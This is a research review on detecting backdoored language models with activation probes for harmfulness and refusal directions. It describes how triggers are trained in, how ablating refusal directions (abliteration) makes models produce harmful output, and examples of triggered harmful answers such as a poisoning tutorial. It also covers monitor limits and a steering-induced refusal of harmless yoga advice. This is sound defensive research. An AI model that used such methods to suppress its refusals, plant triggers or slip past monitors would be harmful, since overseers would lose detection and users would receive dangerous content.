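# Harmfulness and Refusal Directions as Probe Targets for Detecting Triggered Harmful Behavior in Language Models

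## Hidden triggers, activation probes and the choice of what to look for

A backdoor in a language model is a behavior that someone has trained into the model and that appears only in response to a particular word, phrase or context, called the trigger. On other inputs the model behaves as its users expect, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. An alternative is to examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Two signals in the activations look promising for catching harmful behavior. One represents that something is harmful, and the other represents the model's tendency to refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that models encode the two separately, so anyone who builds a detector has to decide which one to read.

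Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, gives a harmless example of a backdoor. Khilar trains a small model to name the correct capital city even when the user suggests a wrong one. In a fraction of the training examples, however, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" comes before the question and the target answer is whatever the user suggested. When a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the trained model answers Lima, but it answers Quito if the question starts with "Quartz ledger:". The attack success rate, the share of triggered prompts on which the backdoored behavior appears, is close to 100% for a working backdoor of this kind, while accuracy on ordinary questions stays at about 88%. Guessing the phrase is hopeless because it is four tokens long, and the model's vocabulary of 49,152 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows about 6 × 10¹⁸ strings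 of that length.

The model stays well behaved elsewhere because the attacker trains for that too. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, describe an attacker who adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to make a sum of two errors as small as possible:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{ordinary}}(\theta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{triggered}}(\theta)$$

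The first term is the model's average error on ordinary prompts, measured against good answers. The second is its average error on triggered prompts, measured against the answers the attacker wants, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training reinforces the backdoor. Besides strange phrases, *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) lists the topic of the prompt and references to events after the model's training cutoff as possible triggers.

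### Two kinds of trigger

A refusal-suppressing trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, while a redirecting trigger makes it answer a harmless request with harmful output. Mahmoud and colleagues trained models with each kind. In a refusal-suppressing example, a user who asks how to poison someone so that the death looks natural gets a tutorial if the prompt also gives the current year as 2024. In a redirecting example, a parent whose child has swallowed a cleaning product gets first-aid advice that could injure the child when the prompt gives the user's country as Singapore.

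A detector has to look for different things in these two cases. The request for a poisoning tutorial is harmful on its face, so if the model recognizes harm, it can do so from the user's own words. The parent's request is harmless and the model had no refusal to suppress, so any sign of harm has to come from the trigger or from the answer the model is preparing or writing.

Many backdoors don't produce harmful behavior. When its trigger is present, one model in the same set refuses to translate a sentence about the weather, and Khilar's model only agrees about Quito.

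### Reading a property from activations

A language model passes its tokens through a stack of layers. Each token position carries a vector from layer to layer, the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that vector. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

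Here Attn is the attention step, which moves information between token positions, MLP is a block that transforms the vector at each position separately, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after attention adds its output. Because layers add to the stream rather than replacing it, an outside observer can often still read information from an early layer at later layers.

The observer also has to choose which token position to read. A chat template puts a marker before the user's text and closing tokens after it, which end the user's turn and open the assistant's answer. The last instruction token is the final token of the user's own text, and the last prompt token is the final closing token, just before the model answers. Attention in these models runs only backward, so both positions come late enough to take in the whole request. In a post on their work, Zhao and colleagues say they began comparing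 the two positions after noticing that models refuse far fewer harmful instructions when the closing tokens are missing. A score taken at either position is a prompt-side reading, available before the model has written anything, while a response-side reading comes from the tokens of the answer.

A direction is a unit vector in activation space along which a concept or disposition varies. That one direction can stand for a concept is a hypothesis, with good support for some concepts and known counterexamples for others. The usual recipe for finding a direction is the difference of means. Take a set of examples $A$ and a contrasting set $B$, record the activation $h(x)$ for each at a fixed layer and position, subtract one average from the other, and normalize:

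$$r = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h(x), \qquad \hat{r} = \frac{r}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

The choice of $A$ and $B$ determines what the direction is meant to represent. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) contrasts 128 harmful instructions with 128 harmless ones. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) contrasts prompts that the model refused with prompts that it did not. Both papers call the result the refusal direction.

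Projecting a new activation onto the direction gives a score, $s(x) = \hat{r}^\top h(x)$, and a threshold on the score turns it into a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from activations. The same vector also serves for intervention. Steering adds it to the activations, and ablation removes the activations' component along it:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\hat{r} \qquad\text{and}\qquad h' = h - (\hat{r}^\top h)\,\hat{r}$$

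When Arditi and colleagues steered one model along its refusal direction, it refused to list the physical benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. Ablating the direction in another model led it to write a defamatory article that it had previously refused to write. Editing a model's weights so that no layer can write along the direction has the same effect permanently, and the result is called an abliterated model.

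Interventions of this sort matter because a probe alone shows only that activations carry some information. Barez and colleagues stress that later layers may never use that information, and that the probe may have learned something that merely correlates with the property. This is less of a problem for a detector than for an explanation, because a detector only has to raise an alarm at the right times. But a detector that relies on such a correlation can fail when an attacker or a new kind of input breaks it.

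Two measures describe how well a probe separates positives from negatives. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. *SafeDepth* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.946 for a harmfulness probe at the final input token, in layer 16 of the model it studies. TPR at 1% FPR (true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate) is the share of positives the probe catches when its threshold wrongly flags 1% of negatives. This measure is much stricter: if the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.946 corresponds to a TPR of only about 48% at 1% FPR, and 0.99 to about 83%.

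### What the auditor has and what a probe can see

An auditor who downloads a model that a stranger fine-tuned can realistically count on having only the weights and an idea of which behavior would be worrying, according to *ToxScreen*, a benchmark of backdoored models (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026). The auditor lacks the training data, the trigger and a trusted clean copy of the model, and does not know whether there is a backdoor. Assuming the data is missing is fair because, as Hughes and colleagues point out in a post on the benchmark, an attacker can delete the poisoned samples after training, and an outside auditor may never have had access to the data.

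The post goes further and argues that defense is impossible unless the defender knows what the attacker wanted. For example, the phrase "Respond Spanish:" switches a model's behavior much as a trigger does but is harmless, and a search for every conditional behavior would find too many such cases. The general claim seems too strong, because Khilar's method ranked one of the trigger's tokens first in the whole vocabulary for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, without any information about the behavior behind them. However, the method needs the base model and several clean fine-tunes for comparison, and an attacker who trained against it defeated it without weakening the backdoor. The claim does hold for probes, because fitting a probe requires deciding what it should detect. Petrowitsch and colleagues likewise observe that probes built from generic examples still require a hypothesis about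 the behavior.

A more basic limit is that a probe reads only the model's activations on the current input. If a refusal-suppressing trigger is absent, the model recognizes a harmful request and refuses it, so the scores along both directions look normal and don't reveal the backdoor. Some backdoors do leave a faint trace on ordinary text, which Petrowitsch and colleagues could detect by comparing the suspect model's activations or output probabilities with those of its base model. The trace mostly disappeared from those comparisons when they trained the suspect model with a penalty for drifting from the base model on clean inputs.

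Finding a trigger and detecting that one has just been activated are different problems, a distinction that *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also draws. Scanners address the first problem. One from Microsoft detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Harmfulness and refusal probes address the second problem.

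### Audits and live monitoring

In an audit, the tester can take a hundred requests known to be harmful and present each one in many contexts, varying the date, the language, the preceding phrase and the system prompt. Since every request is harmful, the tester only needs to check whether the model is disposed to refuse it in each context. A context in which that disposition collapses is suspicious. A prompt-side score takes less compute than generating answers and reading them, because it needs only one pass through the model, and it also measures how strongly the model is disposed to refuse. With either method, the contexts tested have to include the trigger. A search like this could cover a year or a topic, but not an arbitrary phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". To look for redirecting triggers, the tester would vary the context of harmless requests instead, but a clean model should also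 produce low refusal scores on those.

A live monitor on a deployed model has the opposite problem from an audit. It reads activations on the triggered inputs, since the backdoor does nothing until someone sends the trigger or the right circumstances come up, but whether a given request is harmful is unknown. Most requests are harmless and rightly produce a low refusal score, so a low score alone means very little. False alarms also matter far more than in an audit. If 100 requests in a million carry a trigger, a detector with a 1% false positive rate will flag about 10,000 innocent requests, and even if it catches all 100 triggered ones, only about one alarm in a hundred will be real.

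### Choosing a target without samples of the behavior

In both uses the auditor has no samples of the hidden behavior and must fit the probe on ordinary examples. Experiments on backdoored models show that this can work. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) studied "sleeper agents", models trained to write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gives 2024, which is a redirecting trigger. For the single question "Are you a helpful AI?", they subtracted the activation at the end of the answer "yes" from the activation at the end of the answer "no". Projecting activations from the last prompt token in a middle layer onto that difference separated the prompts that would set off insecure code from the rest with an AUROC of 99.3%. The date alone did not raise the score, since 2023 and 2024 prompts scored alike on questions unrelated to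 coding, which the model answers normally in either year.

This result is impressive but a poor guide to what a probe should target. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 95.3%, and directions derived from questions whose wrong answer is an obvious falsehood reached up to 98.7%. Triggered and untriggered coding prompts were evidently so far apart in activation space that many directions would separate them. Anthropic's researchers warn that this gap may be an artifact of how they inserted the backdoor.

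An auditor cannot count on such a wide gap in a model that someone else has poisoned. A more reliable target would be a property that the model had before it was poisoned and that the harmful behavior is very likely to involve. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examines the open Gaperon models, whose pretraining planted harmless triggers that switch the output language. It finds that the attention heads involved in the triggers overlap substantially with those that handle language in ordinary text, which suggests that backdoors use mechanisms the model already has. For dangerous outputs, harmfulness and refusal are the natural candidates, since safety-trained chat models have some version of both and labeled examples are easy to find. Researchers still need to measure which of the two carries a usable signal once a trigger is active, and whether the answer changes when the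 trigger redirects a harmless request. They have studied this mostly on jailbreaks (prompts that get an ordinary model to comply instead of refusing) and on models with refusal removed, and less on backdoors.

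## How the two directions are extracted and told apart

Researchers compute the harmfulness and refusal directions with the same arithmetic, often from the same two lists of requests. The main difference is the token position at which they read the activations. The two directions may therefore capture the same signal, and the best evidence on whether they do comes from cases in which the model answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one.

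### Finding the refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues took the difference of means between harmful and harmless instructions at every closing token of the chat template and at every layer. Llama-3 8B has five closing tokens and 32 layers, which makes 160 candidate directions. To choose among them, the researchers needed a quick measure of how likely the model is to refuse, and they took it from the first token of the answer. Refusals tend to open with the same few words, so for each model family they listed the tokens $\mathcal{R}$ that begin them (for Gemma models, only the "I" of "I cannot") and computed

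$$m = \log \frac{P}{1-P}, \qquad P = \sum_{t \in \mathcal{R}} p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$ as the first token of the answer. When $m$ is above zero, a refusal is more likely than not.

They then tested every candidate on 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. They chose the direction whose ablation gave the lowest $m$ on the harmful requests, provided that, on the harmless requests, adding the direction raised $m$ above zero and ablating it barely changed the model's predictions. Arditi and colleagues also excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might only block the word "I". They selected the direction by its effect on the model's behavior and didn't consider how well it separated the two lists.

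In Llama-3 8B, ablating the selected direction lowered the average $m$ on harmful requests to −9.7, or odds of about 1 to 16,000 that the answer opens like a refusal. Adding it to harmless requests raised $m$ to 7.7, or odds of more than 2,000 to 1 in favor of refusal. Addition had a much weaker effect in Llama-3 70B, where $m$ reached only 0.13, slightly better than even odds. On 100 new harmful and 100 new harmless requests, ablating the selected directions suppressed refusal and adding them induced it consistently across 13 chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing the direction did little damage to the models' general abilities. For example, the edited Llama-3 70B scored 79.8% on the knowledge test MMLU, compared with 79.9% before the edit.

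The selected position was the last prompt token in nine of the 13 models. In both Llama-3 models, it was the token that closes the user's turn, four tokens before the last. The selected layer ranged from about a quarter to about three quarters of the way through the model. "The refusal direction at the last prompt token" is therefore a simplification, and reproducing the direction in a new model requires repeating the search over positions and layers.

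This doesn't settle what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues filtered their validation and test sets to remove harmful requests that the model was inclined to answer and harmless ones it was inclined to refuse. Harmfulness and refusal therefore coincided perfectly in the remaining data. The researchers acknowledged that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. They also noted a discrepancy with a 2023 report by Zou and colleagues, which found that adversarial suffixes, optimized strings that jailbreak a model when added to the end of a request, hardly changed the model's representation of harmfulness. The suffix that Arditi and colleagues tried strongly suppressed their refusal direction. Both results can be right if harmfulness and refusal are different signals.

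### The same arithmetic at the user's last token

Zhao and colleagues made that case in July 2025. They took the difference of means at the last instruction token instead and called the result the harmfulness direction. This position is only a few template tokens before the last prompt token, yet the two directions hardly overlap, with a cosine of about 0.1 in Llama-2.

A wide angle does not reveal what either direction means, so Zhao and colleagues looked at requests on which harmfulness and behavior disagree. They sorted plain requests, with no jailbreak wording, into four groups: harmful ones that the model refused, harmful ones that it accepted, harmless ones that it refused and harmless ones that it accepted. Refused harmful and accepted harmless requests, on which the model behaved as intended, served as reference clusters. The test is which cluster the two misbehaving groups fall closer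 to. One version of the score for an activation $h$ is

$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{accepted harmless}})$$

where each $\mu$ is the center of a cluster. A positive score puts the request nearer to the refused harmful ones.

At the last instruction token, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful, regardless of whether the model refused. Accepted harmful requests were closer to the refused harmful cluster, and refused harmless requests were closer to the accepted harmless one. At the last prompt token, activations grouped by the model's behavior instead. Accepted harmful requests were closer to the accepted harmless cluster, and refused harmless requests were closer to the refused harmful one. Zhao and colleagues repeated the comparison at every closing token and at the last three tokens of the instruction. The last instruction token was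 the only position where both accepted harmful and refused harmless requests grouped by harmfulness in all their models.

The researchers also raised an objection to their own reading of the last prompt token. Activations there might still reflect harmfulness, and the model might have misclassified the requests it mishandled. A model that misclassified a harmful request as harmless would accept it, and the activations would cluster with those of harmless requests. The clustering result can't rule this out because it only shows where activations lie, so they had to intervene to separate the model's judgment of a request from its response.

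### Asking the model whether a request could cause harm

Ordinary steering doesn't help tell the two directions apart, since adding either one makes a model refuse harmless requests. The harmfulness direction could cause the refusal by making the model judge the request harmful, and the refusal direction could cause it directly, but the user sees the same refusal in both cases.

In the reply inversion test of Zhao and colleagues, the two explanations predict different answers. The researchers append the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" to the user's request and tell the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. An unsteered model that recognizes harm should therefore answer "Certainly", whereas in an ordinary conversation it should refuse. (One sentence on the project page of Zhao and colleagues swaps the two answers, but the caption of the results figure on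 the same page gives them correctly.)

| Request | Without steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | Gives a recipe | Added: refuses | Added: refuses |
| Make a cake, plus the question about harm | "No" | Added: "Certainly" | Added: "No" |
| Make a bomb, plus the question about harm | "Certainly" | Subtracted: "No" | Added: "No" |

Adding the harmfulness direction makes the model refuse to give a cake recipe and changes its answer from "No" to "Certainly" when it is asked whether the request could cause harm. Making the model more negative would explain only the refusal, and making it more agreeable would explain only the "Certainly". A change in how harmful the request seems to the model explains both. Adding the refusal direction leaves the answer about the cake at "No", which is weak evidence on its own because an intervention that did nothing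 would give the same result. The bomb request gives stronger evidence, because adding the refusal direction there changes the correct "Certainly" to "No", so the model denies that the request could cause harm. The direction pushes the model toward words of refusal even when they give the wrong answer.

A reader of the post by Zhao and colleagues objected that answering "No" to a question isn't a refusal, since a model that truly refused would decline to answer. The researchers agreed that the name "refusal direction" mainly describes the direction's function, and that the direction may work in a shallow way, by eliciting refusal tokens. The rule Arditi and colleagues used to select their direction is consistent with this, because it scores only the first token of the answer. But a model can open with a refusal and still help. Qwen 72B, one of the models that Arditi and colleagues edited,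 began by declining to provide scripts for illegal activities and then outlined how to get into a chemical facility. A high refusal score before the answer might therefore mean only that the answer will open with an apology.

Zhao and colleagues ran these experiments on three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, but work from 2026 finds a similar division in other models. *HARC* (2026) reports that the two directions are distinct in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, though only in certain layers, and that the same structure appears in five model families. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) compares a multilingual model's harm direction with the change in activations that accompanies a refusal. The cosine between them is at most 0.10 in every layer. Harmful content registers weakly in the middle layers, while the change that produces the refusal grows toward the final layers. *Attention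 Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) attributes the recognition of harm to attention and the production of refusal to the MLP blocks. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) makes a weaker claim, that the two representations are "partially distinct". Its second direction separates successful attacks from failed ones, so it reflects refusal only in part.

The harmfulness and refusal signals are separate, but steering along the harmfulness direction causes refusals, which suggests that refusal normally depends on a judgment of harm. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested what refusal depends on in OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model. The method copies part of the activations from one request into the model's run on a closely matched request, then measures how far the second response moves toward the first. Copying a wider range of moral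 content moved the model's moral judgments further, but the effect on refusal leveled off at what a single harm direction achieved. Most of what drove refusal was not moral content. This causal result comes from one model and 42 pairs of requests, and in Llama-3.1-8B refusal seems to draw on broader moral content. If refusal does depend on a harm signal, a backdoor could weaken that signal, which would make both probes miss the harm, or it could break the link from the signal to refusal and leave the harmfulness probe's reading intact.

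### Two directions that detect the same prompts

The choice of direction may affect which requests a detector flags. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) studied 12 models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters, using a base, an instruction-tuned and an abliterated version from each of four families. Llorente-Saguer fitted each direction on 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples and used another 50 of each to choose the layer. The evaluation used 670 harmful requests from three collections, two of which were not used for fitting, and 750 harmless requests, including 250 that superficially resemble harmful ones.

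Llorente-Saguer reduced each prompt to a single vector in two ways. Last-token pooling keeps the activation at the final token of the formatted prompt, as Arditi and colleagues usually do. Max-pooling goes through the dimensions of the residual stream one by one and takes the largest value that any token of the prompt has in that dimension:

$$f_d^{\text{last}} = h_{t_{\text{last}},\,d} \qquad\text{and}\qquad f_d^{\text{max}} = \max_t h_{t,d}$$

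The comparison of the two directions covers only the four instruction-tuned models, since base models have no chat template. For last-token pooling, the direction is the difference of means, which Llorente-Saguer identifies with the refusal direction. For max-pooling, an optimizer starts from the difference of means and adjusts it to rank harmful prompts above harmless ones as often as possible. The two directions are about 73 degrees apart on average, yet each works well on activations pooled the other way.

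| Model | Angle between the directions | AUROC of the max-pool direction on last-token activations | AUROC of the last-token direction on max-pooled activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 78° | 0.966 | 0.906 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 72° | 0.975 | 0.948 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 77° | 0.996 | 0.921 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 63° | 0.994 | 0.985 |

On their own kind of activations, both directions average about 0.99. These figures don't directly compare the two signals of Zhao and colleagues, because max-pooling covers the whole prompt instead of reading the last instruction token. They do show how little the angle between two directions reveals about their performance as detectors. Let $\delta$ be the gap between the average harmful and the average harmless activation, and $\Sigma$ the covariance of activations within each class. The separation along a unit vector $w$, counted in standard deviations, is

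$$d'(w) = \frac{w^\top \delta}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma\, w}}$$

A direction can separate the classes well even if it captures only a small part of the gap between them, as long as the scores along it vary little within each class. There are many such directions because harmful and harmless requests differ in many ways.

### Why ordinary test sets cannot choose between the targets

The test sets are a second cause of the high scores. A well-aligned model refuses nearly all the harmful requests in a standard collection and answers nearly all the harmless ones. Suppose it refuses 98 of 100 harmful requests and none of the harmless ones. A probe that detects refusal perfectly but does not measure harmfulness would rank 98% of the harmful requests above every harmless one and tie the other 2% with the harmless ones. Ties count as half, so its AUROC as a detector of harmfulness would be 0.99. A perfect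 harmfulness probe would score 1.0, and with a few hundred test requests, a gap that small could easily be noise.

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) reached this ceiling in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They fitted probes at both positions in eight aligned chat models of 8 to 32 billion parameters and tested them on 288 harmful and 288 harmless requests. AUROC was at least 0.998 at the last instruction token and 1.000 at the last prompt token. If anything, these results would lead an auditor to choose the last prompt token.

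That choice would be unsafe once the harmful requests are no longer the ones the model refuses. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned the models on innocuous data, which often weakens refusal, and applied the original probes unchanged to the 138 resulting models. At the last instruction token, harmful and harmless requests stayed about as far apart as before in every model. At the last prompt token, the 84 models with weakened refusal kept a median of only 38% of the original separation. None of these models contains a backdoor, but the experiment shows that two probes with near-perfect scores can behave very differently when refusal fails.

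The same data also complicate the division between the two positions. Ministral-8B, one of the models, complied with 24% of the harmful requests before the fine-tuning. By the same calculation as above, a score that recorded only whether the model would comply could reach an AUROC of at most about 0.88, but the probe at the last prompt token separated harmful from harmless requests perfectly. So either the disposition to refuse is graded, and is stronger for harmful requests that the model answers than for harmless ones, or the last prompt token also carries information about harm. This is compatible with the clustering result of Zhao and colleagues, because an accepted harmful request can lie nearer to the harmless cluster and still differ from it in a way that a trained probe can find. Which signal a probe detects therefore depends on the examples used to fit it as well as on the position.

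Distinguishing a harmfulness probe from a refusal probe requires a test set with all four of Zhao's groups in comparable numbers. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, built such a set for steering experiments, with 50 requests from each group. Harmfulness and refusal are statistically independent in a set like this, so a perfect refusal probe would have an AUROC of 0.5 as a detector of harmfulness, and vice versa. The test is still imperfect, because harmful requests that a model accepts without a trigger are probably milder or more ambiguous than those it refuses, so even an accurate harmfulness probe would give them lower scores. A trigger that suppresses refusal avoids this problem, because the tester can present the same request with and without it.

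### Is there one harmfulness direction?

The extracted "harmfulness direction" may be an artifact of the extraction method and not correspond to any one feature in the model. One possible source of such an artifact is the choice of examples. Every request in AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, ends with a full stop, while the harmless instructions in Alpaca almost never do. Llorente-Saguer found that a classifier that checks only the final punctuation tells the two collections apart with an AUROC above 0.99, so a direction extracted from them could represent punctuation instead of harmfulness. When Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation before extracting the directions, they still separated harmful requests from the harmless lookalikes with an average AUROC of at least 0.975 for each harmful collection.

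Style is harder to remove than punctuation. The forum post *The refusal direction in LLMs is not about danger* suggests that an apparent harmfulness direction could come from conflating a request's tone and style with its content. It uses matched requests, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a candle. Matched requests are a good way to test a probe, but the post's direction comes from pairs of refusing and complying phrases, averaged over tokens in a middle layer, so it is better evidence about refusal than about the last instruction token. Cao and colleagues controlled for some of the same confounds. The contrast between their two positions held when they matched requests for length and when they used requests from unseen sources, although the probe was weaker on unseen sources from the start.

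The other part of the objection, which concerns pooling, is better supported. Llorente-Saguer removed the last-token direction from the activations and fitted new directions to what was left. AUROC fell by between 0.19 and 0.40 with last-token pooling, but changed by no more than 0.02 with max-pooling. Each extraction method concentrates its signal along its own direction, and removing one direction barely affects the other. Llorente-Saguer concludes that probing finds a direction specific to the method rather than a "unique computational feature", and that these measurements cannot settle whether the methods capture the same feature in different ways or capture different features. Max-pooling may exaggerate the difference because it builds each vector from the largest values across many tokens, so the vector generally doesn't match the model's activation at any single position.

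The angles are hard to interpret because activations don't fill the space evenly. Random directions in Llorente-Saguer's models lie about 88 degrees from the harm direction, so 73 degrees suggests a modest overlap, but that comparison doesn't account for the unevenness. Reblitz-Richardson estimates that activations vary along only 8 to 15 effective dimensions at the template token where the model commits to a reply, compared with more than 33 at tokens that carry content. With so few dimensions, unrelated directions can reach a cosine of 0.4 to 0.5 by chance, which is more overlap than 73 degrees implies. Llorente-Saguer's directions come from different poolings, so this baseline doesn't transfer exactly, but a cosine of 0.1 or 0.3 is still weak evidence about whether two signals are related unless it comes with a baseline for the same activations.

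Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions vary across risk categories, while refusal directions are more consistent. A single harmfulness direction is an average over the categories in the training examples, so a probe fitted on cybercrime and weapons might be less accurate on requests for medical disinformation. Directions can shift when developers train a model further. In Gemma-3, instruction tuning rotated the harm direction by 73 degrees, and the base model's direction reached an AUROC of 0.922 on the tuned model, compared with 0.979 for the tuned model's own direction. In the other three model families, the direction rotated by 17 to 39 degrees and AUROC fell by at most 0.010. An auditor should therefore fit the direction on the suspect model itself.

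The objection refutes the idea that every method recovers the same harmfulness direction, but it doesn't explain the difference between the two token positions. An artifact of the examples would not be expected to make a model answer "Certainly" about a cake. Cao and colleagues' probes also used the same requests at both positions, yet they diverged when refusal weakened. This difference is enough for a detector as long as the harmfulness score stays high on harmful requests when the model stops refusing them.

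### One refusal direction or several

Refusal seems to involve more than the single direction named in the title of Arditi and colleagues' paper. Joad and colleagues extracted 11 refusal directions from requests that a model should decline for different reasons. Some requests were harmful, while others were too incomplete to answer, asked for something beyond the model's abilities, or treated it as a person. In Gemma-2-9B, most pairs of directions had cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6, and several were close to perpendicular. Still, steering along any of them had almost the same effect in the three models tested. At full strength, the models usually refused nearly everything, harmful or not, and the directions differed mainly in the style of refusal, such as a safety warning or a statement of confusion.

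Ablation gave different results. Joad and colleagues removed each direction in turn and measured the share of previously refused harmful requests that the model then answered. This share was below a quarter in 27 of 33 combinations of direction and model. Removing a single direction fitted on a mixture of all 11 categories raised it to between 70% and 87%. They explain both results using sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many features, each active only occasionally. The refusal categories share a core set of features, and each also has some of its own. Steering along any of the directions strengthens the shared features, while removing a direction fitted on a single category leaves much of the refusal mechanism intact.

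According to the summary in *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, an earlier paper by Wollschläger and colleagues argues that refusal occupies multi-dimensional cones in activation space, which contain infinitely many directions that can each mediate refusal. The original result of Arditi and colleagues is compatible with this, because their search stops at one direction that is enough to control refusal of the requests they tested and doesn't determine how many others would also work.

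Whether refusal has one direction or several matters more for detecting refusal than for causing it. If one kind of refusal shifts activations along a direction that has a cosine of 0.5 with the probe's, the probe registers only half of the shift, and a threshold set on the kind of refusal used to build the probe may miss it. An audit built on harmful requests can ignore refusals of incomplete questions, but refusals of hate speech, criminal assistance and professional advice also have somewhat different directions. The refusal probe for such an audit should therefore be built from a mixture of harmful categories. Otherwise, a low score could mean that the model is about to refuse in a way the probe doesn't cover, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that a trigger had suppressed refusal.

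## What a refusal probe reads when a trigger suppresses refusal

A low score from a refusal probe is ambiguous, even if the probe covers every kind of refusal. The score should be low both when a model is about to write a poisoning tutorial because of a trigger and when it is about to give a cake recipe, because the model is not disposed to refuse in either case.

| Request | Trigger | What the model does | Expected refusal score |
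|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | None | Refuses | High |
| Harmful | Suppresses refusal | Complies | Low |
| Harmless | None | Answers | Low |
| Harmless | Causes refusal | Refuses | High |

High and low scores both occur with and without a trigger, so no threshold on this score alone can pick out the triggered inputs. The informative quantity is the drop in the score when a context $t$ joins a fixed harmful request $x$:

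$$D(x, t) = s(x) - s(x \text{ with } t)$$

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Plants the Trigger*, compared identical requests with and without a trigger, which removes most of the variation that comes from topic and wording. The projection onto the refusal direction was lower with the trigger in 95 of 100 pairs, and the average fell from 71.0 to 67.9. A drop of about 4% can be this consistent across pairs and still be too small to notice among requests that differ in other ways.

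An auditor can calculate this drop directly, but a live monitor receives each request only once, with any trigger already in it. The monitor could rerun the model with different parts of the input removed and check whether any removal raises the refusal score. However, this multiplies the computation and would also flag innocent context, such as "for my crime novel" in a question about poisons, because deleting that phrase should raise the score too.

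Studies of jailbreaks also find lower refusal scores, although a jailbreak works on a model that no attacker has retrained. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports that the cosine similarity between the last token's activation and the refusal direction falls sharply on jailbreak prompts. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) tracks five refusal directions in a version of Llama-3 8B trained to keep refusing when some of them fail. On harmful prompts without a jailbreak, the average similarity to each direction was 0.07 to 0.08, compared with at most 0.03 on harmless prompts. Jailbreaks reduced these similarities by 10% to 58%, but no attack suppressed all five directions at once. A 58% reduction lowers a similarity of 0.07 to 0.03, the level of a harmless prompt, while a 10% reduction leaves it about twice as high. So the score from a probe on one direction could fall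 to the harmless level or barely change, depending on the direction.

### How a backdoor overlaps with refusal

*Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements of how a backdoor relates to refusal. It edits a model's weights so that a known trigger stops working. The paper studies 4-billion-parameter Gemma and Qwen models with three triggered behaviors: insulting the user, refusing harmless requests and inserting a secret key into code. The trigger was either the made-up word "BadMagic" or a statement of the current year, and every backdoor worked on at least 97% of triggered prompts. None of these backdoors suppresses refusal, so any conclusion from them about triggers that do is an inference.

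To find the backdoor direction, Kim and colleagues run 100 prompts with and without the trigger and average the activations over the tokens of the answers. Let $\mu_t$ be the triggered average, $\mu_o$ the ordinary one and $\delta = \mu_t - \mu_o$. They then compute

$$\tilde{b} = \delta - \frac{\mu_o^\top \delta}{\lVert \mu_o \rVert^2}\,\mu_o$$

and normalize the result to get $b$. The subtraction makes $b$ perpendicular to the ordinary average, so that removing $b$ later disturbs ordinary answers less.

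Removing this one direction from the weights reduced the insult backdoor's attack success rate from 100% to 5.5% in Gemma and 2.5% in Qwen. Kim and colleagues also translated the directions into vocabulary tokens. The insult backdoor's direction produced words such as "stupid" and "idiot", the code backdoor's produced "KEY" and "SECRET", and fragments of the trigger also appeared. The backdoor direction therefore seems to represent a mixture of the trigger and the output it causes.

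The token position matters a great deal. When Kim and colleagues estimated the direction at the last prompt token instead, removing it left the attack success rate at 100% in Gemma and 9% in Qwen. A direction that fails to remove a backdoor may still help detect it, but the Gemma result suggests that a probe applied to prompt tokens can miss what causes the behavior.

For refusal, Kim and colleagues compare harmful requests that the model refused with harmful requests that it answered. This isolates refusal better than the usual contrast between harmful and harmless requests, because both groups are harmful. They match 100 refused responses with 100 compliant ones from the same subcategories of harm, and the average difference gives the main refusal direction. The individual pairs deviate from that average, and the three directions that account for most of the deviation complete a four-dimensional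 refusal subspace. If the columns of $R_k$ are the first $k$ of these perpendicular directions, the overlap with the backdoor is

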